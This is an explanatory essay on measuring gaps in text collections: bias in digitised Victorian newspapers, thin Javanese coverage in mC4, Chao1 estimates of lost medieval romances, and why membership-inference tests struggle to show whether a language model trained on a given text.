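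The archive has a surplus of Liberal titles, but part of their text is hard to find because of text-recognition errors. Of the words most typical of Liberal papers, 42.5% were such errors, compared with 1.5% for Conservative papers. The split between papers costing a penny or less and more expensive ones was similar (38% against under 1%), perhaps because of cheap paper and ink. A misreading gets onto the list just by being more common in one group than in the other, so these percentages are not error rates for the text as a whole. They do suggest that word searches miss more in Liberal papers.

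### Measuring the skew

To express the skew as one number, Beelen and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of proportions. Call the proportions in the archive *p*, the proportions an unbiased archive would have *q*, and the average of the two *m*. Then

JSD(*p*, *q*) = ½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of proportions departs from another:

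KL(*p* ‖ *m*) = Σ *pᵢ* log₂(*pᵢ* ÷ *mᵢ*)

The sum runs over the categories. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if *p* and *q* are identical and 1 if they have no category in common.

In the researchers' own toy case, an archive is 10% Liberal and 90% Conservative, and the standard is an equal split. The average *m* is 30% Liberal and 70% Conservative, so

KL(*p* ‖ *m*) = 0.1 log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.3) + 0.9 log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 0.168

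KL(*q* ‖ *m*) = 0.5 log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.3) + 0.5 log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 0.126

and half of each adds up to about 0.147.

An archive with 90% Liberal papers would also score 0.147, so an auditor has to look at each category's contribution to see which side is underrepresented. The score also doesn't reflect the archive's size. If a fire destroyed 99 of every 100 newspapers regardless of their politics, the proportions would hardly change and the divergence from the original press would stay close to zero, so the scan measures missing titles separately.

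### Three standards of representativeness

The formula leaves open what *q* should be. Beelen and colleagues tried three answers. Under proportional representation, the archive should match the directories. Under equal representation, every category should have the same share. Weighted representation is a compromise that gives small categories more than their proportional share. If the directories list *c* papers in a category and *N* papers in all, the category's weight is

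*c* ÷ (*N* + *k* × *c*)

and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 100%. The researcher chooses *k*. A value of zero gives the proportional standard, and very large values approach the equal one.

Suppose the directories in the toy case list 10 Liberal papers and 90 Conservative ones, the same proportions as in the archive. With *k* = 10, the weights are 10 ÷ 200 = 0.05 and 90 ÷ 1,000 = 0.09, or 36% and 64% after rescaling.

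| Standard | Liberal share it requires | Divergence of an archive that is 10% Liberal |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 10% | 0 |
| Weighted, *k* = 10 | 36% | 0.071 |
| Equal | 50% | 0.147 |

The same archive is perfectly representative or badly skewed, depending on the row.

This happened with the real data too. By the proportional standard, the archive becomes less representative for papers of the 1860s, when the press was expanding fast, and improves again from 1870 onward. By the equal and weighted standards, the bias mostly declines over the century, but only modestly once the comparison includes Radical papers and papers with no stated politics.

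Radical papers are the hardest case because the three standards disagree about them. The archive holds about as many as their share of the directories would predict, so the proportional standard shows no bias against them. By the other two standards, the archive holds too few. There were few Radical titles, but they claimed to speak for the working class, which was most of the population.

Of the three, only the proportional standard isolates the digitisers' choices. The other two also reflect the choices of Victorian publishers, who had commercial reasons to print what property owners wanted to read. A library that wants a more balanced collection has good reason to use the weighted standard when choosing what to scan next, but an auditor looking for where text went missing should start with the proportional one, because scanning cannot recover a Radical newspaper that nobody could afford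 to print.

### Gaps in the directories

Mitchell's directories have biases of their own. Living with Machines warns that newspapers had a motive to exaggerate their circulation to attract advertisers, and that the directories were likely to miss short-lived papers. Several suffragette publications are in the British Newspaper Archive today, but Mitchell did not list them as newspapers. Comparing the archive with the directories would therefore not reveal other unlisted suffragette papers that nobody has digitised. If papers outside the directories were also less likely to be digitised, the true share of digitised titles is below 20%.

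Beelen and colleagues also consulted the British Library's catalogue and found very few titles that appeared in only one of the two lists. This is reassuring about ordinary newspapers, but they did not compare the lists systematically. They present the scan as a way to understand a collection's biases and do not claim it can correct them.

### Candidate lists for web text

Beelen and colleagues suggest that the method would work for any large collection with good enough reference information, ideally from the time the material was made. Timing matters for the web because sites close. A list of news sites operating in 2026 omits those that closed in 2020, so an auditor who used it to check C4, which dates from April 2019, would not check whether C4 includes them.

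Media directories are the closest modern equivalent of Mitchell. *Media Cloud 2.0* (Bermejo, Bhargava and colleagues) describes an open archive of more than 1.8 billion online news stories from around the world. An auditor could draw stories at random from each source and look for them in an open corpus. Adding ratings of political leaning, like those in the studies of which sites block crawlers, would make this a full environmental scan. The result would hold only for the sources on the list. A small newspaper that few sites link to could easily be missing from both Media Cloud and Common Crawl, just as the suffragette papers were missing from Mitchell.

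For books, the obvious choice is a national bibliography, which records what a country's publishers have issued. Libraries usually compile it from the copies that publishers must deposit by law. An auditor could use it to support a claim such as "the corpus contains 3% of the novels published here in the 1990s", with breakdowns by decade, publisher or language. But the auditor also needs a copy of each sampled book, because a catalogue entry contains no passage to search for, and a search for the title will turn up reviews and bookshop pages even if the book itself is missing. National bibliographies also tend to list a newspaper as a single item, regardless of how many issues it published, and they omit forum posts and private letters.

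Unlike the other lists, domain registries are complete for working addresses. Every working .sk address, for example, has to be in the Slovak registry. This let Lawenda establish that Common Crawl had recently missed about three quarters of the working Slovak sites in a random sample. A registry can support claims only about sites. It does not record a site's language or number of pages, and a blog on a shared platform has no entry of its own. Domains that lapsed years ago may also be missing from a current list even though their pages are still in older corpora.

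With speaker counts, an auditor can compare thousands of languages, including many with no newspapers or registries to count. Khanna and Li calculated a representation score for each of 7,613 languages by subtracting its standardised strength in daily life from its standardised presence online. Because standardised values average zero, the scores only compare languages with one another and cannot reveal a shortage that affects all of them equally. A speaker count also gives the number of people who could have written something, whereas Mitchell listed newspapers that were actually printed.

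### Javanese in mC4

Javanese has more than 69 million speakers, most of them in Indonesia. According to *mT5* (2020), the paper in which Google introduced the multilingual corpus mC4, that corpus has 0.3 billion Javanese tokens out of 6.3 trillion. With the world's eight billion people as the reference population, the representation ratio *R* is

(0.3 billion ÷ 6.3 trillion) ÷ (69 million ÷ 8 billion) ≈ 0.0055

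or about 1/180. For Icelandic, with 2.6 billion tokens and about 320,000 speakers, *R* is about 10. That comes to roughly four tokens per speaker of Javanese and 8,000 per speaker of Icelandic.

*One Country, 700+ Languages* (2022), a survey of language technology in Indonesia, gives a much lower figure of 0.6 million Javanese tokens in mC4, and 0.3 million Sundanese ones. These are page counts from the column next to the token counts in Google's table, and the error understates the Javanese token count by a factor of 500. *Quality at a Glance* (2021), a manual audit of several multilingual corpora, independently lists 581,528 Javanese items in mC4, which matches the page count.

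Even the correct count includes a lot of text that is not Javanese. *Quality at a Glance* rated about a hundred Javanese items from mC4 and found that 40% were in another language, 7% were not language at all, and only 19% were natural sentences. The remaining items were short phrases or boilerplate. In Italian, which has a comparable number of speakers, 92% of the sample was correct. In OSCAR, another corpus made from Common Crawl, 97% of the Javanese sample was correct, but OSCAR had only 2,350 Javanese items. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which introduces a Yiddish language model, reports a similar problem in Yiddish, where 42.2% of mC4's documents are genuine, high-quality Yiddish from validated native sources.

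Google raised each language's size in mC4 to the power of 0.3 before calculating its share of mT5's training data. This works much like the weighted standard for newspapers, since a power of 1 would make the shares proportional to size and a power of 0 would make them equal. Javanese rose to 0.43% of the training data, about 90 times its share of mC4's tokens.

| What the auditor counts | Javanese share | *R* against speakers |
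|---|---|---|
| mC4 tokens, from the misread table | 0.00001% | 1/90,000 |
| mC4 tokens, correct figure | 0.0048% | 1/180 |
| The same, keeping only the 53% that raters accepted | 0.0025% | 1/340 |
| mC4 pages | 0.009% | 1/100 |
| Text sampled to train mT5 | 0.43% | 1/2 |

Sampling a language more often adds no new sentences, so the last row does not mean that half the problem was solved. The raters' 53% is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way, and applying it to tokens assumes that good and bad items are equally long.

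When the Google team tried a weighting power of 0.7, which is closer to proportional, the model's accuracy on a test of sentence comprehension rose from 81.5% to 82.8% in Russian but fell from 75.4% to 70.6% in Swahili. *UniMax* (2023) goes further towards equality by giving every large language the same share, which cuts English from 46.6% of the characters in an updated mC4 to 3.2% of the training data. It also limits how often text in small languages is repeated.

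The amount of text in a token varies by language. A tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads, is usually built from counts in a text sample, so it tends to break words from languages that are rare in that sample into more pieces. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (2023) reports that the tokenizer behind ChatGPT and GPT-4 needed about 1.6 times as many tokens for a text in Italian as for the same text in English, and 2.6 times as many in Bulgarian. The ratios for mT5's tokenizer will differ, but 0.3 billion Javanese tokens probably contain less text than 0.3 billion English ones.

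Speakers may not be the right reference population either. Most Javanese speakers also know Indonesian, the language of schools, government and the national press. mC4 has 69 billion tokens of Indonesian, 230 times as many as of Javanese. Someone who speaks Javanese at home may use it to write to friends on WhatsApp, which crawlers don't reach, but post publicly in Indonesian. Nobody has a list of everything published in Javanese, but if that were the reference population, *R* could be far higher than 1/180.

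Wikipedia offers a partial check. *One Country, 700+ Languages* finds more than 3 GB of Italian articles and less than 50 MB of Javanese ones, a ratio of at least 60, compared with 540 in mC4. Volunteers write Wikipedia, so its ratio partly reflects which communities have people with the time and internet access to contribute. The larger gap in mC4 may come from the rest of the web, Common Crawl's selection or Google's processing, but the two ratios alone cannot separate these causes.

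Counting websites doesn't settle whether mC4 has too little Javanese or too much, either. In August 2026, W3Techs reported in *Usage of Javanese as content language broken down by data center providers* that Javanese was used on less than 0.1% of the websites whose language it knew. Javanese's share of mC4 is about a twentieth of its share of websites if the website share is just under 0.1%, but nearly five times its share of websites if that share is 0.001%.

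The speaker comparison shows that a model built from mC4 is trained on very little Javanese text for each person who might want to use it in Javanese. That is reason enough for a developer who wants to serve those people to look for more text. The comparison is much weaker evidence that Common Crawl or Google lost Javanese text that was already online.

### The web has no directory

Mitchell could list newspapers because a newspaper was a business with a name, an address and space to sell, and advertisers would pay to know about it. Nobody has a comparable reason to list every web page. Even Mitchell's directories listed only titles, and no list of every article in the Victorian press has ever existed.

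A larger corpus is an unreliable substitute for the missing directory, because corpora made from the same crawls can differ enormously. In mC4, Chinese has 39 billion tokens, a third as many as Vietnamese. In *FineWeb2* (2025), a newer multilingual corpus that also comes from Common Crawl, Chinese has 544 billion words, more than ten times as many as Vietnamese. Tokens and words are different units, but that difference is too small to explain the change. An auditor would find either far too much Chinese in FineWeb2 or most of it missing from mC4, depending on which corpus was the standard.

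An auditor can still make sound claims about the parts of the written record that have lists. For the minority-language newspaper, a press directory would give the title, a national bibliography would give the years it ran, and a domain registry would give its web address. Searching a corpus for that address would find the 300 surviving articles, while the newspaper's index would list 6,000. The audit would still miss the cannery workers' dialect, because a census would probably count its speakers under the newspaper's language.

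More lists would reduce the gaps but not eliminate them. When two incomplete lists cover the same material, the size of their overlap is evidence of how much both have missed.

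## Estimating how many works left no trace

Suppose a library catalogue lists 400 of the newspapers once printed in a region, a press directory lists 300, and 200 titles are on both lists. The catalogue includes two thirds of the directory's titles. If it also includes two thirds of all the region's newspapers, the region had 400 ÷ ⅔ = 600 newspapers. The two lists together contain 500, so about 100 newspapers would be on neither.

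The true number is higher than the estimate if the same newspapers tend to get onto both lists. This is common because large, long-running papers are easier to notice. In 1998 the computer scientists Steve Lawrence and Lee Giles applied this reasoning to the overlap between search engines' results and estimated that the web had at least 320 million pages, more than any one engine had indexed. The figure was a minimum because the engines tended to find the same popular pages.

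### The Chao1 formula

Ecologists have a related method that needs only one survey. They count how many species observers saw once, how many they saw twice, and so on, and use an unseen-species model to estimate how many nobody saw. The statistician Anne Chao published the best-known model, now called Chao1, in 1984:

*f*₀ ≥ (1 − 1/*n*) × *f*₁² ÷ (2*f*₂)

Here *f*₀ is the number of unseen species, *f*₁ the number seen once, *f*₂ the number seen twice, and *n* the total number of sightings. At least one species must have been seen twice, or the formula divides by zero.

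For old books, each work counts as a species and each surviving copy as a sighting. Suppose scholars know 1,000 works, 400 of them from one copy and 100 from two. Then *f*₁² ÷ (2*f*₂) = 160,000 ÷ 200 = 800 lost works. The term in brackets, which corrects for small samples, lowers this result by less than one because the 1,000 works have at least 2,100 copies between them. There were therefore at least 1,800 works, and at most about 56% survive.

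We can derive the 800 by assuming that all works had the same chance of leaving copies, with an average of λ surviving copies each, and that copies survive independently. The number of works with one copy is then λ times the number with none, and the number with two is λ/2 times the number with one. In the example, 400 works have one copy and 100 have two, so λ/2 is 0.25 and λ is 0.5. The number of works with no copy is therefore 400 ÷ 0.5 = 800.

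Real works differ in popularity, and those that left no copy were on average scarcer than those that left one. The rate of 0.5 is therefore too high for the lost works, and dividing 400 by a lower rate gives more than 800, so Chao1 gives a minimum for the number of missing works. This minimum is close to the true number only if the works with no copy and those with one were originally about equally scarce.

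### Medieval romances as species

In *Forgotten Books*, Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022) applied Chao1 to medieval heroic and chivalric fiction, such as the romances about King Arthur. They took the titles from scholarly inventories for six languages and counted the handwritten medieval copies of each work. A scrap of parchment from a later book's binding counted as a copy, and a volume containing three romances counted as one copy of each.

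| Language | Works known | In one copy | In two copies | Works surviving, at most (95% interval) | Copies surviving, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 75 | 45 | 13 | 49% (34–67) | 7.5% |
| English | 69 | 42 | 8 | 39% (23–57) | 4.9% |
| French | 222 | 90 | 21 | 54% (43–64) | 5.4% |
| German | 128 | 36 | 19 | 79% (65–92) | 14.5% |
| Icelandic | 117 | 44 | 28 | 77% (63–91) | 16.9% |
| Irish | 188 | 69 | 54 | 81% (70–91) | 19.2% |
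| All six | 799 | 326 | 143 | 68% (63–74) | 9.0% |

The last column comes from an extension of Chao1 that estimates how many more copies someone would have to find to see every missing work at least once. By this estimate, about 40,600 copies once existed across all six languages, of which 3,648 are known.

The 68% figure is a little high. The separate estimates for the six languages add up to about 1,290 works, compared with 1,170 when the languages are pooled, and 799 is only 62% of 1,290. Pooling mixes literatures with very different losses, which puts the minimum further below the true total.

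Small counts also make the results for single languages sensitive to small changes in the data. The formula gives an estimate of at least 110 unseen English works, but finding a second copy of one of the 42 single-copy romances would lower that minimum to 93. The English figure also depends on what counts as English literature. Romances in Anglo-Norman, the French of medieval England, had much the same audiences, and including them raises the estimated share of works that survive to 52%.

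An "unseen" work may still survive. It may be uncatalogued in an archive, or exist only in copies made too late to be counted. Kestemont and colleagues excluded eight Irish texts because their copies were too late, and these are presumably among the estimated 44 unseen works in Irish.

### Why some literatures survived better

Kestemont and colleagues draw attention to evenness, the degree to which copies are spread equally over works. For example, two literatures might each have ten works and 100 manuscripts. In the first, every work has ten copies, while in the second, one work has 91 and the other nine have one each. If 90% of the manuscripts are lost at random, about 6.5 works survive on average in the first literature and about two in the second.

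The Irish and Icelandic literatures were much more even than the other four. Ecologists find a similar evenness among species on islands, and Kestemont and colleagues suggest that isolation may preserve both stories and animals. Carrie Manore, a mathematical modeller interviewed for Scientific American's *How Much Medieval Literature Has Been Lost?*, found the idea interesting but thought it needed more work. German literature is an obvious difficulty for the idea, because its works survived about as well as those from the islands, though it had neither their isolation nor their evenness.

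The evidence for evenness also comes from the same counts of surviving copies as the survival estimates, so the two are not independent. The counts stop around 1450 for French but continue to about 1550 for Icelandic and 1600 for Irish, where print took over later. The youngest Irish manuscripts have therefore had about 150 fewer years to be lost than the youngest French ones, which may explain part of the islands' advantage in survival.

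### Checks and later criticism

Historians had already estimated the loss of manuscripts by checking how many books listed in medieval library catalogues can still be found. In the Holy Roman Empire, about 7% of ordinary manuscripts and 20% of luxury ones survive, which fits Chao1's estimate of 9% well. However, the catalogues come from protected collections and often omit cheap books, and they can be used to check the estimated loss of copies, not of works. For works, Kestemont and colleagues compared Chao1 with three other estimators. The ranking of languages was similar, but for French the alternatives gave survival rates of 37% to 51%, all below Chao1's 54%.

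Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2026), in *On the transmission of texts*, object that survival is not like drawing a random sample. Old manuscripts have had longer to perish than recent ones, and a scribe can copy a work only if an earlier copy still exists. They simulated traditions in which scribes copy manuscripts for 250 years and losses continue for another 250, with rates of copying and loss fitted to medieval French romances. In three versions of the simulation, 42%, 48% and 66% of works survived. Chao1, applied to the simulated survivors, estimated survival at between 87% and 90%.

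Chao1 gives only a maximum for survival, so those results do not refute it, but a maximum of 87% is not much use when the true survival rate is 42%. The simulation also has a weakness, which is that it hardly ever produces a work with a great many copies, whereas the real literature has several. Camps and colleagues think this is why Chao1 did so badly on the simulated data. The two methods give much closer estimates for the real French works.

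The estimates differ more for older texts. In *Transmission and Survival of Iberian Patristic Texts (3rd–5th Centuries)* (2025), Guidi, Moins and Camps studied 61 surviving prose works by early Christian writers from Spain and Portugal. Sixteen survive in one copy and four in two, so Chao1 gives a minimum of 93 original works. A simulation of copying and loss gave about 313. The two figures are compatible because Chao1 gives only a minimum, but a total of 93 would mean that 66% of the works survive, while 313 would mean 20%. Guidi and colleagues do not choose between them.

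### Sightings in a training corpus

An auditor who wanted to apply Chao1 to a training corpus would first have to decide what to count as a species and what to count as a sighting, and there are at least three options.

| Species | Sightings | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Copies of each text in the corpus | Copies arrive in batches; developers delete them |
| Websites | Separate crawls that captured the site | Crawls favour the same sites; sites open and close |
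| Authors | Texts by each author | Most pages do not identify the author reliably |

Web copies of a text are not independent, although counting them looks like the closest equivalent to counting manuscripts. A news agency's report may appear on 300 websites because they all take the same feed, so a crawler that finds one copy will probably find many more. Medieval copies of a romance mostly ended up in different places, and whether one survived had little to do with whether another did.

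The number of copies may also reflect how often people posted a text rather than how likely a crawler was to miss it. If a crawler captured all of a tiny web with 9,000 texts posted once and 100 posted twice, nothing would be missing, yet the formula would give 9,000² ÷ 200 = 405,000 unseen texts. Chao1 is meant for collections that are a small sample of what existed. That is a safe assumption for manuscripts if nine tenths have perished, but nobody knows whether it holds for a given part of the web.

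Deduplication then removes the counts that the formula needs. If it works perfectly, no text has two copies, so the formula gives no result. If it misses some duplicates, the result is misleading. Take the earlier example of 1,000 works, of which 600 have more than one copy. Suppose the software reduces 570 of them to a single copy but leaves two copies of the other 30. There are now 970 works with one copy and 30 with two, and the estimate of unseen works rises from 800 to about 15,700, a figure that reflects the software's mistakes rather than the number of missing works. To avoid this, developers would have to record how many copies of each text they found before deleting any.

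Websites are easier to count from Common Crawl's index, but successive crawls return to many of the same sites. In Lawenda's Slovak sample, recent crawls had captured 2,010 working sites and missed 5,777. If 300 of the captured sites had appeared in exactly one crawl and 300 in exactly two, Chao1 would give a minimum of 150 unseen sites. That minimum would be correct, but an auditor who mistook it for an estimate of the number missing would think the crawls were nearly complete.

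Sites that open or close between crawls cause the opposite error and raise the estimate. A site that existed for only one month can appear in only one monthly crawl, however easy it was to find, so it adds to *f*₁. Because the two errors push the estimate in opposite directions, the auditor can no longer be sure that the estimate is a minimum.

Authors would be the most interesting species to count for an auditor who wants to know whose writing is missing. But the auditor must assign each text to the right author, and many people write online under several names. Someone who posts once under each of four names would count as four authors seen once each. Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2026) warn of a similar problem with manuscripts in *Saved in translation?*, where two scraps of the same romance can be mistaken for two different works. Such errors have a large effect because the formula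 squares *f*₁. If 40 of the 400 single-copy works in the first example were really scraps of better-known ones, the estimate of unseen works would be 648 instead of 800.

The method is more likely to work with collections that different people built in different ways. An auditor could compare the sites in Common Crawl with those in a national library's web archive, provided the library did not choose its sites by following the same links. The overlap would still give no information about material that neither could have collected. No crawl could pick up the cannery workers' unwritten dialect, for example. The medieval estimates have the same limit, because they cover only written stories, not those told aloud.

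### A number without titles

Even a perfect estimate would give only the number of missing works. The figure of 110 unseen English romances does not reveal the title or subject of any of them. But counts can sometimes show what kind of work is missing. In *Saved in translation?*, Kestemont and colleagues matched French and Dutch romances that tell the same story. They identified 38 shared stories and estimated that there had been at least 57, with an interval from 45 to 165. Of roughly 50 lost Dutch stories, at least 17 had probably existed in French too.

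For a training corpus, a similar comparison between languages might suggest that the missing texts include many translations, but it would not supply the texts themselves.

The counts can also help an auditor decide whether to keep looking. The chance that the next copy found will belong to an unrecorded work is roughly *f*₁ ÷ *n*, a rule that goes back to Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking. For the medieval romances, this is 24% in English (42 ÷ 176) but only 6% in French (90 ÷ 1,473). The rule assumes that new copies turn up in the same way as the old ones, so a low figure for a web corpus would mean that another crawl of the same kind would add few unrecorded works, while a library's unscanned newspapers might still add many.

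The titles of lost works have to come from other evidence. In 1417 the books of a Flemish nobleman, John of Gistel, included one in Dutch about the Knight of the Lion. It was probably a translation of *Yvain*, a French romance that still exists. No copy of the Dutch version survives, and scholars know of it only from a record of his books.

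## Testing whether a model was trained on a given text

Overlap counts, filters and searches all require some access to the corpus, but for most commercial models, outsiders have access only to the model itself. Training raises the probabilities a model gives to the text it learns from, so a tester can use those probabilities to judge whether a particular text was in the training data. This technique is called membership inference. If it worked well, the editors of the minority-language newspaper could run their 6,000 articles through a model and find out which ones its developer had used.

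### Scoring a text

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The simplest score, the loss, measures how improbable the actual tokens were on average:

loss(*x*) = −(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*(*xᵢ*)

Here *n* is the number of tokens, *p*(*xᵢ*) is the probability of the *i*-th token given the tokens before it, and ln is the natural logarithm. Take the sentence "The ferry was late again", with each word as one token and invented probabilities:

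| Token | Probability | −ln *p* |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| ferry | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| was | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| late | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| again | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The last column adds up to 10.60, so the loss is 10.60 ÷ 5 = 2.12. The tester chooses a threshold and flags every text with a loss below it as a training text.

Some texts are easy to predict whether or not the model trained on them. A list of the days of the week will have a low loss in any case, and a poem full of unusual words may have a high one even after training. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, describe the usual corrections:

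| Score | How to calculate it | The ferry sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Zlib | Loss ÷ size of the text in bytes after compression | 2.12 ÷ 32 = 0.066 |
| Min-K% (here *K* = 40) | Average of −ln *p* over the *K*% least likely tokens | (4.61 + 2.30) ÷ 2 = 3.45 |
| Reference | Loss − loss under a second model | 2.12 − 2.50 = −0.38 |

Zlib, a common compression program, shrinks repetitive text to very few bytes, so dividing by the compressed size raises the score of a text that is easy to predict only because it repeats itself. The compressed size also grows with length, so scores are comparable only between texts of similar length. Min-K% relies on the idea that an unseen text usually contains a few tokens to which the model assigns a very low probability, like "ferry" here, and that training on the text makes even those tokens more probable.

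The reference score compares the model with a second model that did not train on the text. If the second model has a loss of 2.50 on the ferry sentence, the sentence is fairly hard to predict, and the first model does unusually well on it. A good second model is hard to find because developers collect from the same web, so their corpora overlap.

For all of these scores, a lower value is stronger evidence that the model was trained on the text. Calculating any of them requires the probabilities of individual tokens, which anyone can compute for an open-weight model but many commercial services do not provide.

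### Measuring how well a test works

Researchers usually summarise a test by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training text above a random unseen one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Baidoo and Diboo (2026), in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*, argue that the AUC can make a useless test look effective, and simple arithmetic supports this.

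Suppose test A identifies a fifth of all training texts with certainty and does no better than chance on the rest. Its AUC is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Test B identifies none with certainty but gives all training texts slightly lower scores, so that its AUC is also 0.6. If each test's threshold is set to wrongly flag only 1% of unseen texts, test A flags about 21% of the training texts, while test B flags about 2.5% if its scores follow a bell curve. This is why careful studies report the true positive rate (the share of training texts a test flags) at a low false positive rate (the share of unseen texts it flags).

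Even a 1% false positive rate can be too high. If 200 of 100,000 candidate texts were in the training data, test A would correctly flag about 42 of them and wrongly flag about 998, so only 4% of the flagged texts would actually have been in the training data.

### Early successes and their collapse

The technique comes from privacy research. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) used it to attack classifiers, including ones they had trained through Google's and Amazon's commercial services. One of their datasets contained hospital discharge records, where just knowing that someone's record is in the data reveals that they were in hospital.

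Tests on language models also looked promising at first. WikiMIA, a test set introduced with the Min-K% method, consists of Wikipedia pages about events. Pages from before 2017 serve as training texts, and pages from after January 2023 serve as unseen ones. Later scoring methods reached an AUC of 0.84 on WikiMIA.

Duan and colleagues got very different results with Pythia, a family of open models trained on The Pile. Part of The Pile had been set aside for testing, so the training texts and the unseen texts came from the same sources and years. For the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, five scores had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.56 over the whole corpus. GitHub code was the only source on which any score had an AUC above 0.6.

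The researchers gave two kinds of reason. First, developers train language models on enormous corpora and go through the data about once, so each text leaves little trace. Second, unseen text can closely resemble training text. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in unseen Wikipedia pages also occurred somewhere in The Pile. When the researchers changed a few words in a training text, the tests classified it as unseen, often more confidently than texts that really were unseen. This would matter when testing for a newspaper whose scanned copy contains recognition errors that the version in the corpus does not.

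Duan and colleagues traced the earlier successes to differences in the texts' dates. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built "blind" classifiers for eight published test sets. These classifiers examine only the texts and never query a model. On WikiMIA, one that counted words identified 94.7% of the training texts at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 43.2% for the best membership test. A rule based only on the latest date mentioned in the text identified 52.3%.

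Narrowing the gap in dates to one month reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Physics and computing papers posted in March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a marker from one conference's template. On this set, the blind classifier identified 2.7% of the training texts at a 1% false positive rate, and the best membership test identified 2.5%.

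The membership tests' results on these sets are therefore no evidence that they detect training, though this doesn't prove that they were detecting dates. New scores with the same weakness still appear. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026) subtract a measure of the model's uncertainty at each token from the loss, which is a sensible way to correct for predictable text. But they report gains on WikiMIA and a similar set split by date, so the new score may just be better at telling old text from new.

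### OLMo-Detect

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026) is the most careful comparison of these tests. It uses OLMo 2, the predecessor of the Olmo 3 models, because that model's whole training corpus is public, including the data for pretraining, a shorter "mid-training" stage on selected text, and the post-training that prepares a model for users.

They took the unseen texts from the same sources as the training texts. For web pages, they compared unseen pages that the OLMo team's quality filter had narrowly rejected with training pages it had narrowly accepted. They discarded any unseen text if 20% or more of its 13-token sequences occurred in the training data, which left an average overlap of 5.3%. A program then searched the corpus for an equal number of training texts with nearly the same total length, similar dates where known, and similar word frequencies. It compared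 word frequencies using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Beelen and colleagues also applied to newspapers' politics.

A blind word-counting classifier, like the one that had exposed the flaw in WikiMIA, served as a check. Its AUC averaged 0.50 and was within 0.02 of chance in all nine domains.

The researchers then tried 15 unsupervised tests, which need no labelled examples, on four OLMo 2 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. These are the average AUCs:

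| Test | Pretraining | Mid-training | Post-training | All stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Zlib | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Min-K% | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Average of all the tests | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest of the 15 methods, came first overall. Pretraining is the stage that matters most to an auditor, and the best method scored 0.61 on pretraining text.

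Three supervised tests, which learn from texts already known to be in or out of the model's training data, did no better. The best also reached 0.68, and it fell to 0.61 on a kind of text it had not learned from.

The high mid-training figures come from a single kind of data. The eight better tests had an AUC of 0.86 on mathematics problems written for training sets, compared with 0.59 on everything else. Ordinary mathematical web pages were no easier to detect than other text. Repetition does not explain the difference, since the web pages in the test appeared nine times each in the training data, while one of the mathematics sets appeared only 1.5 times.

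The tests worked slightly better on larger models. The average AUC rose from 0.56 at 1 billion parameters to 0.60 at 13 billion, then only to 0.61 at 32 billion. The leading commercial models are much larger, but this trend gives little reason to expect the tests to work better on them.

Shi and colleagues also repeated the experiment with training texts chosen at random instead of matched ones. AUCs changed by up to 0.42 in no consistent direction. On mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised the AUC of the loss score by 0.29 and lowered the AUC of the zlib score by 0.31. An auditor with badly matched texts therefore cannot assume that the result is too optimistic, because it may be too pessimistic.

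A drawback of the matching is that web pages that barely passed a quality filter are not typical of a corpus. The models had also gone through post-training, which may have weakened the traces of earlier text.

### A model and its twin

The tests might do badly because outsiders lack a good reference model. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) trained many reference models on C4 for LiRA, one of the strongest attacks that use them. The attack worked better than chance on models with up to 1 billion parameters, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

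In October 2026, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm came close to the ideal comparison in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents, each pair from the same source and similar in length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which document in each pair to insert into the training data. With these documents added, they reran the official mid-training stage of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which covers 50 billion tokens. The Allen Institute had already released a model trained from the same starting point on the same data in the same order, but without the insertions, and this served as the control.

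For each inserted document, they calculated how much more probable it was under their model than under the twin, then subtracted the same figure for its partner. For 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not trained on before, a single exposure raised the log-probability by an average of 0.0221 per token, or about a 2% increase in each token's probability. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, so the effect is real.

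It is also too small and variable to identify individual documents. With the twin as reference, the test had an AUC of 0.767 but detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a 1% false positive rate. If one candidate in 500 were a training text, more than 99% of the flagged documents would be false positives. A refined score that allows for random variation within each document detected 8.8%.

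No outsider has a twin of a commercial model. The researchers therefore tried weaker references too, and calculated how many pairs a tester would need to detect training on a whole collection in 80% of attempts:

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|
| None (Min-K%) | 0.527 | not given |
| Released model from before the stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Rerun with the same data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
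| Exact twin | 0.767 | 13 |

The third row shows that the random order of the data matters little. But the rerun used the official data, which a developer would have to disclose, so this result does not show that a good reference is easy to make.

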